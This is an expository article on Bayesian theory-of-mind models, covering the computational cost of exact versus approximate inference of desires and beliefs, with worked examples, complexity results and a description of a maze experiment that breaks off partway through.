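# Exact and approximate Bayesian inference of desires and beliefs: what each costs and how approximation compares with simpler models

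## Inferring what someone wants and believes from what they do

Mentalizing, or theory of mind, is the attribution of mental states such as desires and beliefs to another agent to explain or predict its behaviour. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) gives the example of a colleague who walks towards the office kitchen with a mug in her hand. An onlooker concludes that she wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen. This conclusion holds even if the onlooker knows that the coffee has just run out, because she acts on what she believes, whether or not it is true.

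Bayesian theory of mind is a family of models for inferring people's desires and beliefs from their actions. Each model describes how desires and beliefs cause actions, then applies Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for learning from evidence, to work backwards from the actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents an influential early version. Planning means working out what to do given a goal and some beliefs, so inverse planning means working out which goals and beliefs would have made the observed actions sensible.

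Inferring desires and beliefs from behaviour is harder than predicting behaviour from them, because many explanations can fit the same behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back. She may be behaving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. To choose among these explanations, an observer needs some idea of what people tend to want and must assume that they pursue it more or less efficiently.

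### The parts of the calculation

The mental variables are the things that the observer cannot see. Take two of them, a desire *d* and a belief *b*. Each pairing of a particular desire with a particular belief is one hypothesis about the person. Before the person does anything, the observer gives every hypothesis a prior probability, P(d, b), which carries background knowledge such as how often this colleague drinks tea. A planning model then states what someone with desire *d* and belief *b* would probably do. Applied to the action *a* that the observer actually saw, it yields the likelihood, P(a | d, b), which is the probability of that action if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the observation:

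P(d, b | a) = P(a | d, b) × P(d, b) / Z

Here Z is the normalizing constant, the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis:

Z = Σ P(a | d′, b′) × P(d′, b′), over all pairs d′, b′

Dividing by Z makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. Z is also the probability that the model as a whole assigned to the action in advance, so a very small Z means the person did something the observer hardly expected. Pöppel and Kopp identify calculating Z as the computationally demanding step, since it requires a sum over all possible mental states, and the number of states multiplies with each mental variable added.

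The planning model still needs a rule for turning desires and beliefs into probabilities of actions. People do not always take the best available action, so most models in this family use the Boltzmann action rule, also known as softmax:

P(a | d, b) = exp(β × U(a, d, b)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, d, b)), over all available actions a′

U is the utility of an action, or how well it serves desire *d* given belief *b*. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, utility is the negative of the expected cost of getting to the goal, where a straight step has a cost of 1 and a diagonal step √2.

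The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the utilities have no effect, so every action is equally probable. As β grows, the best action comes to have nearly all of the probability. The better of two actions is exp(β × difference in utility) times as probable as the other. The observer has to assume some value for β. A high value fits direct, efficient routes very well and erratic ones very badly, while a low value fits most routes tolerably but none closely.

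### Coffee or tea

Suppose an observer is trying to infer whether a person wants coffee or tea, and whether the person believes the coffee is in the kitchen or the lounge. Everyone knows the tea is in the lounge. The person walks to the kitchen.

Only one of the four hypotheses makes that walk sensible. Someone who wants tea should go to the lounge wherever she thinks the coffee is, and so should someone who wants coffee and believes it is in the lounge. If the sensible room is worth one unit of utility more than the other and β is about 2.2, the Boltzmann rule gives the sensible room a probability of 0.9 and the other room 0.1. With equal priors, the calculation is as follows.

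| Wants | Believes the coffee is in the | Prior | Likelihood of walking to the kitchen | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | kitchen | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| coffee | lounge | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| tea | kitchen | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |
| tea | lounge | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.083 |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 0.3, and dividing each entry by 0.3 gives the posterior.

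How strongly the walk supports the leading hypothesis depends on both assumptions behind the table. Halving β changes the likelihoods to 0.75 and 0.25 and lowers that hypothesis's probability to 0.5, while doubling β raises it to 0.96. If the observer keeps the original β but knows that this person chooses tea four times out of five, the probability is again only 0.5.

The example also shows why an observer has to judge desire and belief together. Adding up rows gives a probability of 0.83 that she wants coffee and 0.83 that she believes the coffee is in the kitchen. An observer who kept only those two figures and treated desire and belief as independent would get 0.69 for the leading pair instead of 0.75, and 0.028 for "wants tea, believes lounge" instead of 0.083. They are not independent, because what the walk shows about her belief depends on what she wants. The walk is strong evidence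 about where she thinks the coffee is if she wants coffee, which puts "kitchen" at 0.9, but it is no evidence if she wants tea, which leaves "kitchen" at 0.5.

Fixing the belief beforehand distorts the inference more. If the coffee is in the lounge and the observer assumes that she knows this, two hypotheses remain, that she wants coffee and that she wants tea. Each gives her walk to the kitchen a probability of 0.1, so the posterior is 0.5 for each. She was going to get coffee, but the observer has learned nothing about whether she wants any. If the observer had instead assumed that she believed the coffee was in the kitchen, the posterior for coffee after the same walk would have been 0.9.

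### How closely the models match human judgements

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people's judgements follow this pattern. Participants watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and were told the dot was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people saw the dot travel towards one of three marked goals, past a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place.

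A model in which the agent can change its goal along the way correlated best with people's average ratings in the first two experiments, at 0.97 and 0.95. A model that allows for subgoals did best in the third, at 0.96. The simplest model, which gives the agent a single fixed goal, had correlations of 0.82, 0.57 and −0.03 across the three experiments.

A rule that needs far less computation did nearly as well as the fuller models in the first two experiments. It takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards and ignores the rest of the path, and its correlations with people's ratings were 0.96 and 0.91. The rule and the fuller models give much the same answer on most trials, but they differ where the history of the path matters. In some trials the dot went around the wall although it could have gone through the gap, and its next steps suited goal A and goal B equally well. People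 rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The simpler rule ignores the detour and gave the two goals almost equal probability. In the third experiment, an extended version of the rule reached a correlation of only 0.54. A high overall correlation is therefore rather weak evidence that the full calculation is necessary. The case for it rests on the few trials where the path's history matters and on the third experiment.

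The models in the 2009 experiments infer an agent's goals but not its beliefs. They assume that the agent sees the whole maze, so its beliefs match the facts. Baker and colleagues chose this case partly because it is much simpler to compute. Optimal planning for an agent that is unsure of its surroundings is intractable, meaning that exact calculation is impractical for all but small problems. In 2017, Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a successor model that also infers beliefs. In its main scenario, a hungry student looks for a food truck on a campus where buildings block the view, and the observer must infer both which truck the student prefers and what the student expected to find around the corner.

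Pöppel and Kopp count the 2017 model among those whose inferences correlate well with human ratings, but they caution that researchers built each of these models for its own scenario, often tuned the parameters to maximize the correlation, and usually scripted the behaviour that people and models judged. Agreement with human raters also shows only that a model's answers resemble an onlooker's, which can be wrong.

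People sometimes make systematic errors when inferring what others want and believe. In a classic test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the ball to a box. Children under four typically answer incorrectly when asked where Sally will look on her return. Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, argue that models of near-optimal inference explain the successes of mentalizing well but explain systematic mistakes like this one poorly. Adults make mistakes too. Pöppel and Kopp cite work by the psychologist Boaz Keysar in which people projected their own view of a situation onto their conversation partner, which Keysar attributed at least partly to limits on working memory.

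### Good enough: Simon's satisficing

If computation is scarce, some of these mistakes may result from a sensible effort to save it. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who worked on economics, organisations and psychology. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, ranks every outcome and calculates the best choice. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex.

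Simon replaced the goal of finding the best option with an aspiration level, which separates satisfactory options from unsatisfactory ones. A person selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above $15,000, without estimating the probability of a better offer next week. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not. Settling for a satisfactory option can greatly reduce the search. Simon tried out two chess positions and estimated that the next sixteen moves allow about 10²⁴ continuations. Looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one reduced the lines worth examining to fewer than 100.

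Simon came to call this satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), he distinguished two ways of doing it. A decision-maker can simplify the problem until the best answer is computable, or keep a more realistic problem and accept a satisfactory answer. His example of simplifying is a company that must plan production without knowing future demand. If it assumes all its costs follow quadratic curves, the best decision rule is a simple linear formula that requires only the expected values of future sales. The formula is optimal for the assumed costs and, at best, satisfactory for the real ones. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

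In *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2018), Pöppel and Kopp extended satisficing from choosing to mentalizing. Satisficing mentalizing means inferring mental states only as well as the situation requires, with no more computation than the observer can manage. Simon's two routes closely resemble the two main ways of dealing with the computation that Bayes' rule requires.

One response is to simplify the model by dropping some mental variables, or fixing them by assumption, and computing the exact posterior over the rest. If the observer assumes that the colleague knows where the coffee is, two hypotheses remain instead of four. Pöppel and Kopp propose a switching model, which uses one such simplified model at a time and re-evaluates that choice when behaviour becomes too surprising.

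Quillien and Taylor-Davies derive a different small model by asking what an observer with limited capacity should track. Their simulated observer predicts which of several boxes an actor will open in search of an item. The actor may not have seen where the item went, and the item may have changed boxes since. They capped how much information the observer could take in about the actor, then solved for the most useful information to keep. When the cap is tight, it is often best to track only whether the actor knows the item's true location and ignore where the actor thinks it is. The observer then predicts that the actor will open the correct box if they know the location and could open any box if they don't. This observer makes mistakes in the same kinds of cases as young children and non-human primates. The result is most pronounced when the item rarely moves without the actor seeing, and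 it assumes that the observer already tracks the item's true location for its own purposes, so doing so takes no extra capacity.

The other response is to keep the full model, with every hypothesis still open, and estimate the posterior instead of computing it exactly. The most common technique is sampling, which examines a limited number of hypotheses drawn at random. Pöppel and Kopp mention evidence that people may do something similar, since some familiar reasoning errors, such as ignoring how common something is, look like the result of working from only a few samples.

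An observer who wrongly assumes that the colleague knows the coffee is in the lounge will compute a probability of 0.5 that she wants coffee, and more computation on that model will not change this. An observer who keeps all four hypotheses but estimates roughly might give the leading pair a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. With a sound sampling method, more samples will tend to bring that estimate closer to the exact value of 0.75.

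## Why the exact answer becomes expensive

The coffee example has four hypotheses and one observed action, so working out its exact posterior takes a minute with a pencil. Enumeration, the most direct exact method, follows the same procedure for a model of any size, one hypothesis at a time. The cost is roughly a product:

cost ≈ H × c × T

H is the number of hypotheses, T is the number of steps the observer has seen, and c is the computation needed to evaluate one hypothesis on one step of behaviour. Most of c is planning, because the observer must work out what someone with those desires and beliefs would do to tell how probable a step is. Often one plan covers every step. The observer then plans once per hypothesis and only looks up a probability at each step, so the total computation is closer to H × (planning + T × lookup).

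Exact inference by enumeration takes time proportional to the number of hypotheses, H, though people sometimes mistakenly call it exponential in the hypothesis space. H itself grows exponentially with the number of mental variables. If each of k variables can take m values, then H = m^k. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 hypotheses, twenty give about a million and thirty about a billion. Adding a fifth drink to a model with four increases the computation time by a quarter, but adding another yes-or-no variable about the person doubles it.

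### Counting the hypotheses

Pöppel and Kopp recorded people steering a figure through small mazes to one of four coloured exits. Each participant played some rounds without seeing which exit had which colour, and others without seeing the walls until they came close. The full model therefore has one hypothesis for each combination of which of the 4 exits the person wants, which of the 24 possible assignments of colours to exits they believe in, and whether they know the walls, giving 4 × 24 × 2 = 192 hypotheses.

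| What the observer leaves open | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| The exit the person wants | 4 |
| The exit, and where the person thinks each colour is | 96 |
| The exit, the colours, and whether the person knows the walls | 192 |
| The exit, the colours, and every wall layout the person might believe in | about 1.8 × 10⁸⁰ |

In the last row, the observer treats beliefs about walls in the same way as beliefs about colours. Each of the 260 cells in the 13 by 20 grid either contains a wall or does not, so there are 2²⁶⁰ possible layouts, about 1.85 × 10⁷⁸. Pöppel and Kopp note that discarding layouts with unreachable exits would still leave far too many. They also doubt that people consider every possible placement of walls.

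The freespace assumption, borrowed from robotics, reduces the number of possible wall beliefs from 10⁷⁸ to 2. Under this assumption, a person who does not know the maze treats every unseen cell as passable until a wall comes into view. The 192 hypotheses therefore exclude anyone who is convinced of a wall that isn't there. If such a person takes a long detour around the imaginary wall, an exact calculation over the 192 will attribute the detour to something else.

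### Beliefs that come in degrees

Each of the 24 colour beliefs in that model is a definite opinion. Real beliefs are often weaker. For example, someone might think that the red exit is probably on the left. Such a belief is a probability distribution over the n possibilities. There are infinitely many of these distributions, so an observer who wants to enumerate them has to round the probabilities to multiples of 1/K. Each rounded belief divides K equal portions of probability among the n possibilities, so the number of beliefs is the binomial coefficient C(K + n − 1, n − 1).

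For two rooms and steps of a quarter, the formula gives 5, because the person can assign the kitchen a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. For 24 arrangements of exits, the numbers rise quickly.

| Step size | Beliefs about 24 arrangements | Hypotheses in the full maze model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (definite opinions) | 24 | 192 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 2,400 |
| 1/4 | 17,550 | 140,400 |
| 1/10 | 92,561,040 | 740,488,320 |

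Even the finest of these grids omits the belief of a person who has no idea which exit is which and gives each arrangement a probability of 1/24. The coarsest grid that includes this belief has steps of 1/24 and contains about 16 trillion beliefs. A modeller would do better to add the belief by hand, and a short list of plausible beliefs is often a better use of computation than a finer grid.

The food-truck models combine graded beliefs with graded desires. In the first version, from *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), a student choosing lunch gives each of three trucks a value from −20 to 100, in steps of 20. Seven possible values per truck make 343 possible desires. The student can see one truck from the start and has to guess whether the hidden parking spot holds the second truck, the third or nothing. Baker and colleagues put these beliefs on a grid of resolution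 seven as well. If that means seven levels from 0 to 1, there are 28 possible beliefs and 9,604 joint hypotheses.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added an experiment with three food carts in three places, two of which might be closed. The 6 arrangements of the carts and 4 combinations of open and closed give 24 possible worlds, so a grid of quarter steps would again contain 17,550 beliefs. They acknowledge that their program works through the full joint space of beliefs and desires, which could become intractable in more complex settings.

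### When people change their minds

Each hypothesis so far has been a fixed state of mind, but if desires or beliefs can change between steps, each hypothesis becomes a whole history of mental states. With M possible mental states at each of T steps, there are M^T histories. The maze model has 192 mental states, and the shortest route in any of its mazes takes 21 moves, which gives about 9 × 10⁴⁷ histories.

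An observer can get the same answer without listing the histories, provided that the next mental state depends only on the current one. The method, forward recursion, stores one number for each mental state: the total probability of all the histories that end in that state and fit the behaviour so far. When a new action arrives, the observer updates each number:

F_t(m) = P(a_t | m) × Σ P(m | m′) × F_{t−1}(m′), over all previous states m′

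P(m | m′) is the probability of moving from state m′ to state m, and P(a_t | m) is the likelihood of the latest action. Each step updates M numbers, and each update sums M terms, so T steps take about M²T operations. For 192 states and 21 moves, that is 774,144 operations.

Suppose a colleague thinks the coffee is in the kitchen and the tea is in the lounge. She takes two steps towards the kitchen, then one towards the lounge. Each step has a 0.9 probability of being towards the room where she thinks the drink she wants is. Between steps, she changes her mind about which drink she wants with probability 0.1. At the start, she is equally likely to want either drink.

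| Step | Wants coffee | Wants tea |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the kitchen | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Towards the kitchen | (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.369 | (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Towards the lounge | (0.369 × 0.9 + 0.009 × 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.0333 | (0.369 × 0.1 + 0.009 × 0.9) × 0.9 = 0.0405 |

Dividing the tea entry in the last row by the row's sum gives a probability of 0.55 that she now wants tea. The table covers all eight possible histories, such as coffee, coffee, tea, without listing them. If her desire could not change, the same three steps would give coffee a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.45, and the last step would count as a slip.

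The recursion gives the student's current mental state. To infer what she wanted earlier in light of what she did later, the observer adds a second pass that runs backwards from the last step and takes about as much computation as the first. Baker and colleagues describe their 2011 calculation as analogous to this forward-backward algorithm. They needed the backward pass because they asked people what the student had believed before setting off.

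Some changes of mind add no histories for the observer to enumerate. In the food-truck models, the student's desires stay constant during an episode, and the student updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. The student's starting beliefs and what came into view therefore determine the later beliefs, so the observer only has to enumerate starting beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) also uses a posterior over a goal and an entire sequence of beliefs, but the other player in its game knows the relevant facts from the beginning, so each version of the facts allows only one sequence. The squared term in M²T comes from changes that the observer cannot predict from what the person saw.

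### Several people, and beliefs about beliefs

If an observer considers four hypotheses about each colleague, there are 16 joint hypotheses for two colleagues and 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, for ten. If the ten fetch their drinks separately, and nothing about one is evidence about another, the observer can solve ten separate problems with 40 hypotheses in total. The observer can no longer separate the problems if the colleagues respond to each other, for instance by following whoever seems to know where the coffee is.

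The amount of computation grows even faster when people have beliefs about other people's beliefs. Ann might have any of the five graded beliefs about whether the coffee is in the kitchen. Bob's belief about Ann's belief is a distribution over those five possibilities, and there are 70 such distributions if probabilities move in steps of a quarter. Carol's belief about Bob's belief about Ann's belief is a distribution over those 70, and there are 1,088,430 of these. Adding one more person raises the count above 10²².

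Most models therefore limit how many levels deep agents reason about each other. In the 2017 food-truck model, the observer reasons about a student who doesn't reason about anyone else. Pöppel and Kopp describe PsychSim, a simulation of school bullying whose agents have beliefs about each other, and report that its designers left out deeper levels to save computation. People may also save effort this way. Pöppel and Kopp cite findings that people usually reason only one or two levels deep, although they can manage six or seven.

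### The price of one hypothesis

The likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 in the coffee example's table came from an assumed difference in utility between two rooms. In a maze, the utility of a step depends on how long the rest of the route will be, so computing the likelihood requires finding that route. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) uses a planner to estimate the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Inverse planning therefore includes ordinary planning, repeated for each hypothesis that would lead to a different plan.

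The easier case is a person who can see everything relevant. The standard description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, their costs, and the probabilities of what each action leads to. The planner looks for V(s), the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = min over actions a of [cost(a, s) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)], summing over next states s′

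Value iteration, a common way to solve it, starts with a rough guess of each state's value and recalculates it from the values of neighbouring states until the values barely change. In a 260-cell maze with four possible moves, one pass takes at most 1,040 small calculations. The finished table shows how good each move is from every cell, so the observer can use it for any route the person takes to that goal.

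Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding an optimal policy for such a process is complete for P. This means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. They took this as a sign that even highly parallel computers are unlikely to solve the problem very fast, but polynomial time is good by the standards of planning.

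The time needed to compute an optimal policy is polynomial in the number of states, but that number multiplies with each added fact, just as the number of hypotheses does. If a door can be open or shut and a key can be in the person's hand or on the floor, a maze of 260 cells has 1,040 states, and ten more yes-or-no facts raise that to about a million. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, found that when a very compact description of this kind replaces a list of states, computing the optimal policy can provably take more than polynomial time in the length of the description.

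Impossible goals can require especially long searches. A planner can stop once it finds a route, but to establish that no route exists, it may have to search every reachable state. Zhang and colleagues studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a small grid. Most models of goal recognition use planners that cannot handle unsolvable goals, so the researchers wrote one that stops if it finds no new states for a fixed number of rounds. It took an average of 36 steps to classify a puzzle as unsolvable, while human players gave up after about 15.

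### Two planner calls per goal

A full table of values tells the observer what to expect from every cell, including many that the person never goes near. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to obtain a likelihood from just two numbers per goal. The first is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches goal G and includes the observed actions O in the right order. The second is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without doing so. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is:

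P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

If the observed actions are a detour on the way to G, Δ is positive and the likelihood is below one half. If reaching G without those actions would require a detour, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half.

In the paper's main illustration, an agent wanders from the bottom of an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals. Straight moves have length 1 and diagonal moves √2. After six steps, the shortest path to goal A that includes those steps has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2, and the shortest path that does not has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1. The difference is about 3.2 for goal A, but only about 0.8 for goal C. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so if the priors are equal, C is about seven and a half times as probable as A.

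Ramírez and Geffner use an ordinary planner without modifying it. They add a marker to the problem description that becomes true only if the agent performs the observed actions in order. For each possible goal, they run the planner twice, once to reach the goal with the marker true and once with it false. A problem with 20 possible goals takes 40 planner calls, regardless of the number of observed steps.

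They tested three planners on a puzzle of this size in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. When every action was visible, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan took 2,100 seconds per problem on average and always ranked the true goal first or tied for first. A planner that returned the best plan it could find within a time limit was just as accurate and took 242 seconds. A greedy planner that accepted the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but ranked the true goal first or tied for first in only 73 per cent of cases. On a delivery problem with ten goals, the greedy planner took 8 seconds instead of 525 and lost no accuracy.

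Even with perfect planning, the formula is an approximation. The exact likelihood adds up the probabilities of all the plans that contain the observed actions, but Ramírez and Geffner count only the lowest-cost plan that contains them and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Suppose four plans of equal cost lead to a goal and only one contains the observed actions. Adding up the plans gives a likelihood of 0.25, while the two-call formula gives 0.5. The error is small if the lowest-cost plan is much more probable than the others, but it can be large on an open grid with many equally short routes.

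The method also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that both the agent and the observer know the starting situation completely. It can therefore infer what people want only when they have no mistaken beliefs.

### Planning without the full picture

Modeling the colleague who walks to an empty coffee pot requires a different planner, because someone who cannot see everything has to act on beliefs, update them along the way, and sometimes go and look. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP planner has to find the expected cost of reaching the goal from every belief, whereas an MDP planner needs it only for every state of the world.

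Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, give the example of a man who opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. He is looking for item A, item B or both. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4, while B is most likely to be in drawer 2. He also has a 0.2 chance of overlooking an item in the drawer he searches. A planner that ignored beliefs could not explain why he returns to drawer 1. But if he is looking for A and has searched both drawers once without success, Bayes' rule again gives a probability of 0.6 that A is in drawer 1, so it is sensible to look there again. Their method starts with priors of 0.4 for A alone, 0.4 for B alone and 0.2 for both, and arrives at 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16.

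In the worst case, planning takes much more computation when the person has only partial knowledge of the world. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists think that such problems need more than polynomial time, although nobody has proved it. Planning is hard here because a good plan has to specify a response to whatever the person might see, and with two possible observations at each step, there are about a million possible sequences after twenty steps.

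If a person sees nothing at all, the plan is a fixed list of actions, and a computer can quickly check how good a given list is. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this version of the problem is NP-complete, so finding the best list is hard, but probably less hard than planning for someone with partial sight. They also showed that an agent with partial sight probably cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory at each step, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Rintanen (2001), in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, cites a 1999 result by Madani and colleagues that if there is no limit on how long the agent may act, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a good enough policy exists.

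These are worst cases, and the problems in experiments on mentalizing are usually much easier to solve. Ramírez and Geffner's POMDP planner took 3.4 seconds to prepare values for three goals in an office with 2,304 states, and 10.1 seconds for five goals in a kitchen with 69,120. Baker and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that modern approximate solvers can handle millions of states, and they used such solvers both there and in 2011. Their posterior is therefore exact only in that it sums over every hypothesis on the grid, since each likelihood in the sum comes from an approximate plan.

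An observer can avoid the harder planning problem by assuming that the person's beliefs are true, which turns the POMDP back into an MDP. Baker and colleagues tested such a true-belief model in the food-cart experiment, where 176 people watched a hungry student's route and judged which cart was in which place. Under cross-validation, the full model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91 and the true-belief model's was 0.63, though the second figure is imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 0.83). The lower correlation is unsurprising because the students walk around to find out where the carts are, which a student who already knew would have no reason to do.

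Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, consider it psychologically implausible that an observer computes the best plan for every possible goal in advance. They model people who plan only part of the way ahead.

### Exact answers without full enumeration

Forward recursion gives an exact answer without going through every combination, because the past affects the future only through the present mental state. This is a case of conditional independence, which means that once the observer knows one variable, a second carries no further information about a third.

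Suppose that someone may or may not have told all ten colleagues that the coffee has moved. The observer can no longer treat the colleagues as ten separate problems, because one colleague's walk to the lounge is evidence of an announcement, and so bears on what the others believe. Listing every combination would take 2 × 4¹⁰, or about two million, rows. But the problems separate again if the observer assumes either that the announcement took place or that it did not. Doing 40 calculations under each assumption gives the exact posterior.

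Treewidth measures how far a model allows this kind of saving. An exact method can remove variables one at a time by summing over the values of each. To remove a variable, it builds a table of that variable and all the others still tied to it. The treewidth is the number of variables in the largest such table, minus one, when the variables are removed in the order that keeps that table as small as possible. With n variables, m values per variable and a treewidth of w, the work is at most about n × m^(w+1). The announcement example has 21 variables, but no table needs more than three of them (the announcement, one person's desire and that person's belief), so its treewidth is 2. Going from ten colleagues to twenty would therefore only about double the work.

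Mentalizing does not always have such a convenient structure. If the ten colleagues discuss where to meet and all go to the same room, that single choice depends on all their desires and beliefs, and the largest table has to include every one of those variables. The same can happen within one mind. If a person weighs thirst, hurry, the weather and a wish to avoid the boss before taking a walk, that one walk depends on all four. Low treewidth is more common across people, or across moments in time, than among the reasons for a single decision. In general, exact inference is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP.

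Treating desires and beliefs as independent when they are not can reduce the computation. Baker and colleagues suggest in the 2017 paper that people might infer desires first, from a neutral assumption about beliefs, and then use the inferred desires to work out the beliefs. On the 2011 grid that would take 343 + 28 = 371 evaluations instead of 9,604, but it would not generally give the exact posterior. Pöppel and Kopp's full model makes a similar approximation. It sums over all 192 combinations to predict the next move, but it weights each one by the product of three probabilities, for the exit, the colours and the walls, which the observer updates separately. As in the coffee example, such a product loses the dependence between desire and belief.

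Reusing calculations saves work without any loss of accuracy. In Pöppel and Kopp's maze, someone who wants the red exit and thinks it is in the top left corner should take the same route as someone who wants the blue exit and thinks it is there. The likelihood depends only on which of four places the person is heading for and whether they know the walls. The 192 hypotheses therefore need only eight sets of distances, although the four for people who do not know the walls need revising whenever a new wall comes into view. The saving is larger in the 2011 food-truck model, where Baker and colleagues solved one planning problem for each of the 343 desires, since a POMDP solution covers every belief.

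Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, built this kind of saving in computation into memo, a programming language for models of people who reason about each other. It enumerates hypotheses with operations on whole arrays of numbers, which suit modern graphics processors, and stores intermediate results for reuse. Its project page reports models that run 3,000 or more times faster. That can cut the time a researcher needs to fit a model to data from a month to a quarter of an hour. The speedup helps less against exponential growth. Each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of hypotheses, so a model that runs 3,000 times faster can include only eleven more of them in the same time.

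### A game small enough to enumerate

Many questions about mentalizing fall well within these limits. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, studied when people choose to learn by watching someone else. The player moves around a 12-by-11 grid towards a treasure chest, which may be behind a coloured barrier. An amulet opens the barrier, and only one of several wizards has it. Talking to the wrong wizard wastes points. On each turn, the player can either use 3 points to move or 1 point to watch another character take a step. That character usually knows which wizard has the amulet, but may be heading for a different chest and not need it.

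To estimate whether watching is worthwhile, the model infers which chest the other character wants and which wizard that character believes has the amulet. There are one or three chests, so with five wizards, for example, there would be at most 15 hypotheses. Ying and colleagues use a particle filter, a method designed for approximate inference that normally draws a limited number of hypotheses at random. They instead assign one particle to each pair of goal and belief, so the filter covers every hypothesis and the inference is exact. They also calculate the posteriors for every path in advance and store them.

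Inference is only part of the computation in this game. For each hypothesis, the model also simulates the other character's future steps to determine how soon they would reveal the right wizard, and at what remaining cost to the player. It averages these costs using the posterior and compares the result with the cost of searching alone. With two characters to watch, the model does this for both. It can treat them separately because neither character's actions affect the other, so the number of hypotheses doubles instead of being squared.

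At the decision stage, Ying and colleagues drop goals and beliefs with a probability below 0.1. This departs slightly from the exact calculation, and it works only because the lists are short. With more than ten equally likely wizards, each would have a probability below 0.1, so all of them would be dropped.

Across four experiments, with 298 participants in the final analysis, the model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with how long they did watch. Ying and colleagues fixed all the parameters in advance, so fitting cannot explain the agreement. On a stricter measure that also penalizes errors in the absolute amount, the model scored 0.89, while versions that lacked either the inference about goals and beliefs or the comparison of costs scored at most 0.21. People watched somewhat longer than the model predicted, and Ying and colleagues suggest curiosity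 or caution as reasons. A more thorough search could not close this gap, because the model already considers every hypothesis in its space.

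## The maze experiment that compared full, simplified and switching models

The treasure game was small enough that Ying and colleagues did not have to choose between accuracy and speed. Pöppel and Kopp designed their maze study to measure how much accuracy an observer loses, and how much time it saves, by using a smaller model. They ran several models on the same recordings of human behaviour and measured how well each predicted people's moves and how long each took to run. They published the first results in 2018 and a longer analysis in 2019.

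### Six mazes and three states of knowledge

Pöppel and Kopp recruited 122 people online and paid each €0.20 to steer a smiley through six mazes. The 110 who finished all six and the 12 who stopped earlier completed 687 trajectories in total. Each maze came in two variants with different starting points or exits. Participants saw each maze once and played two mazes in each of three conditions.

- No uncertainty: participants saw the whole maze and a single exit, and had to reach it.
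- Destination uncertainty: participants saw the whole maze and four exits, and had to find the one with a given colour. The exits looked identical until the smiley had a clear line of sight to them.
- Path uncertainty: participants saw where the exit was, but only the parts of the maze within three cells of the smiley.

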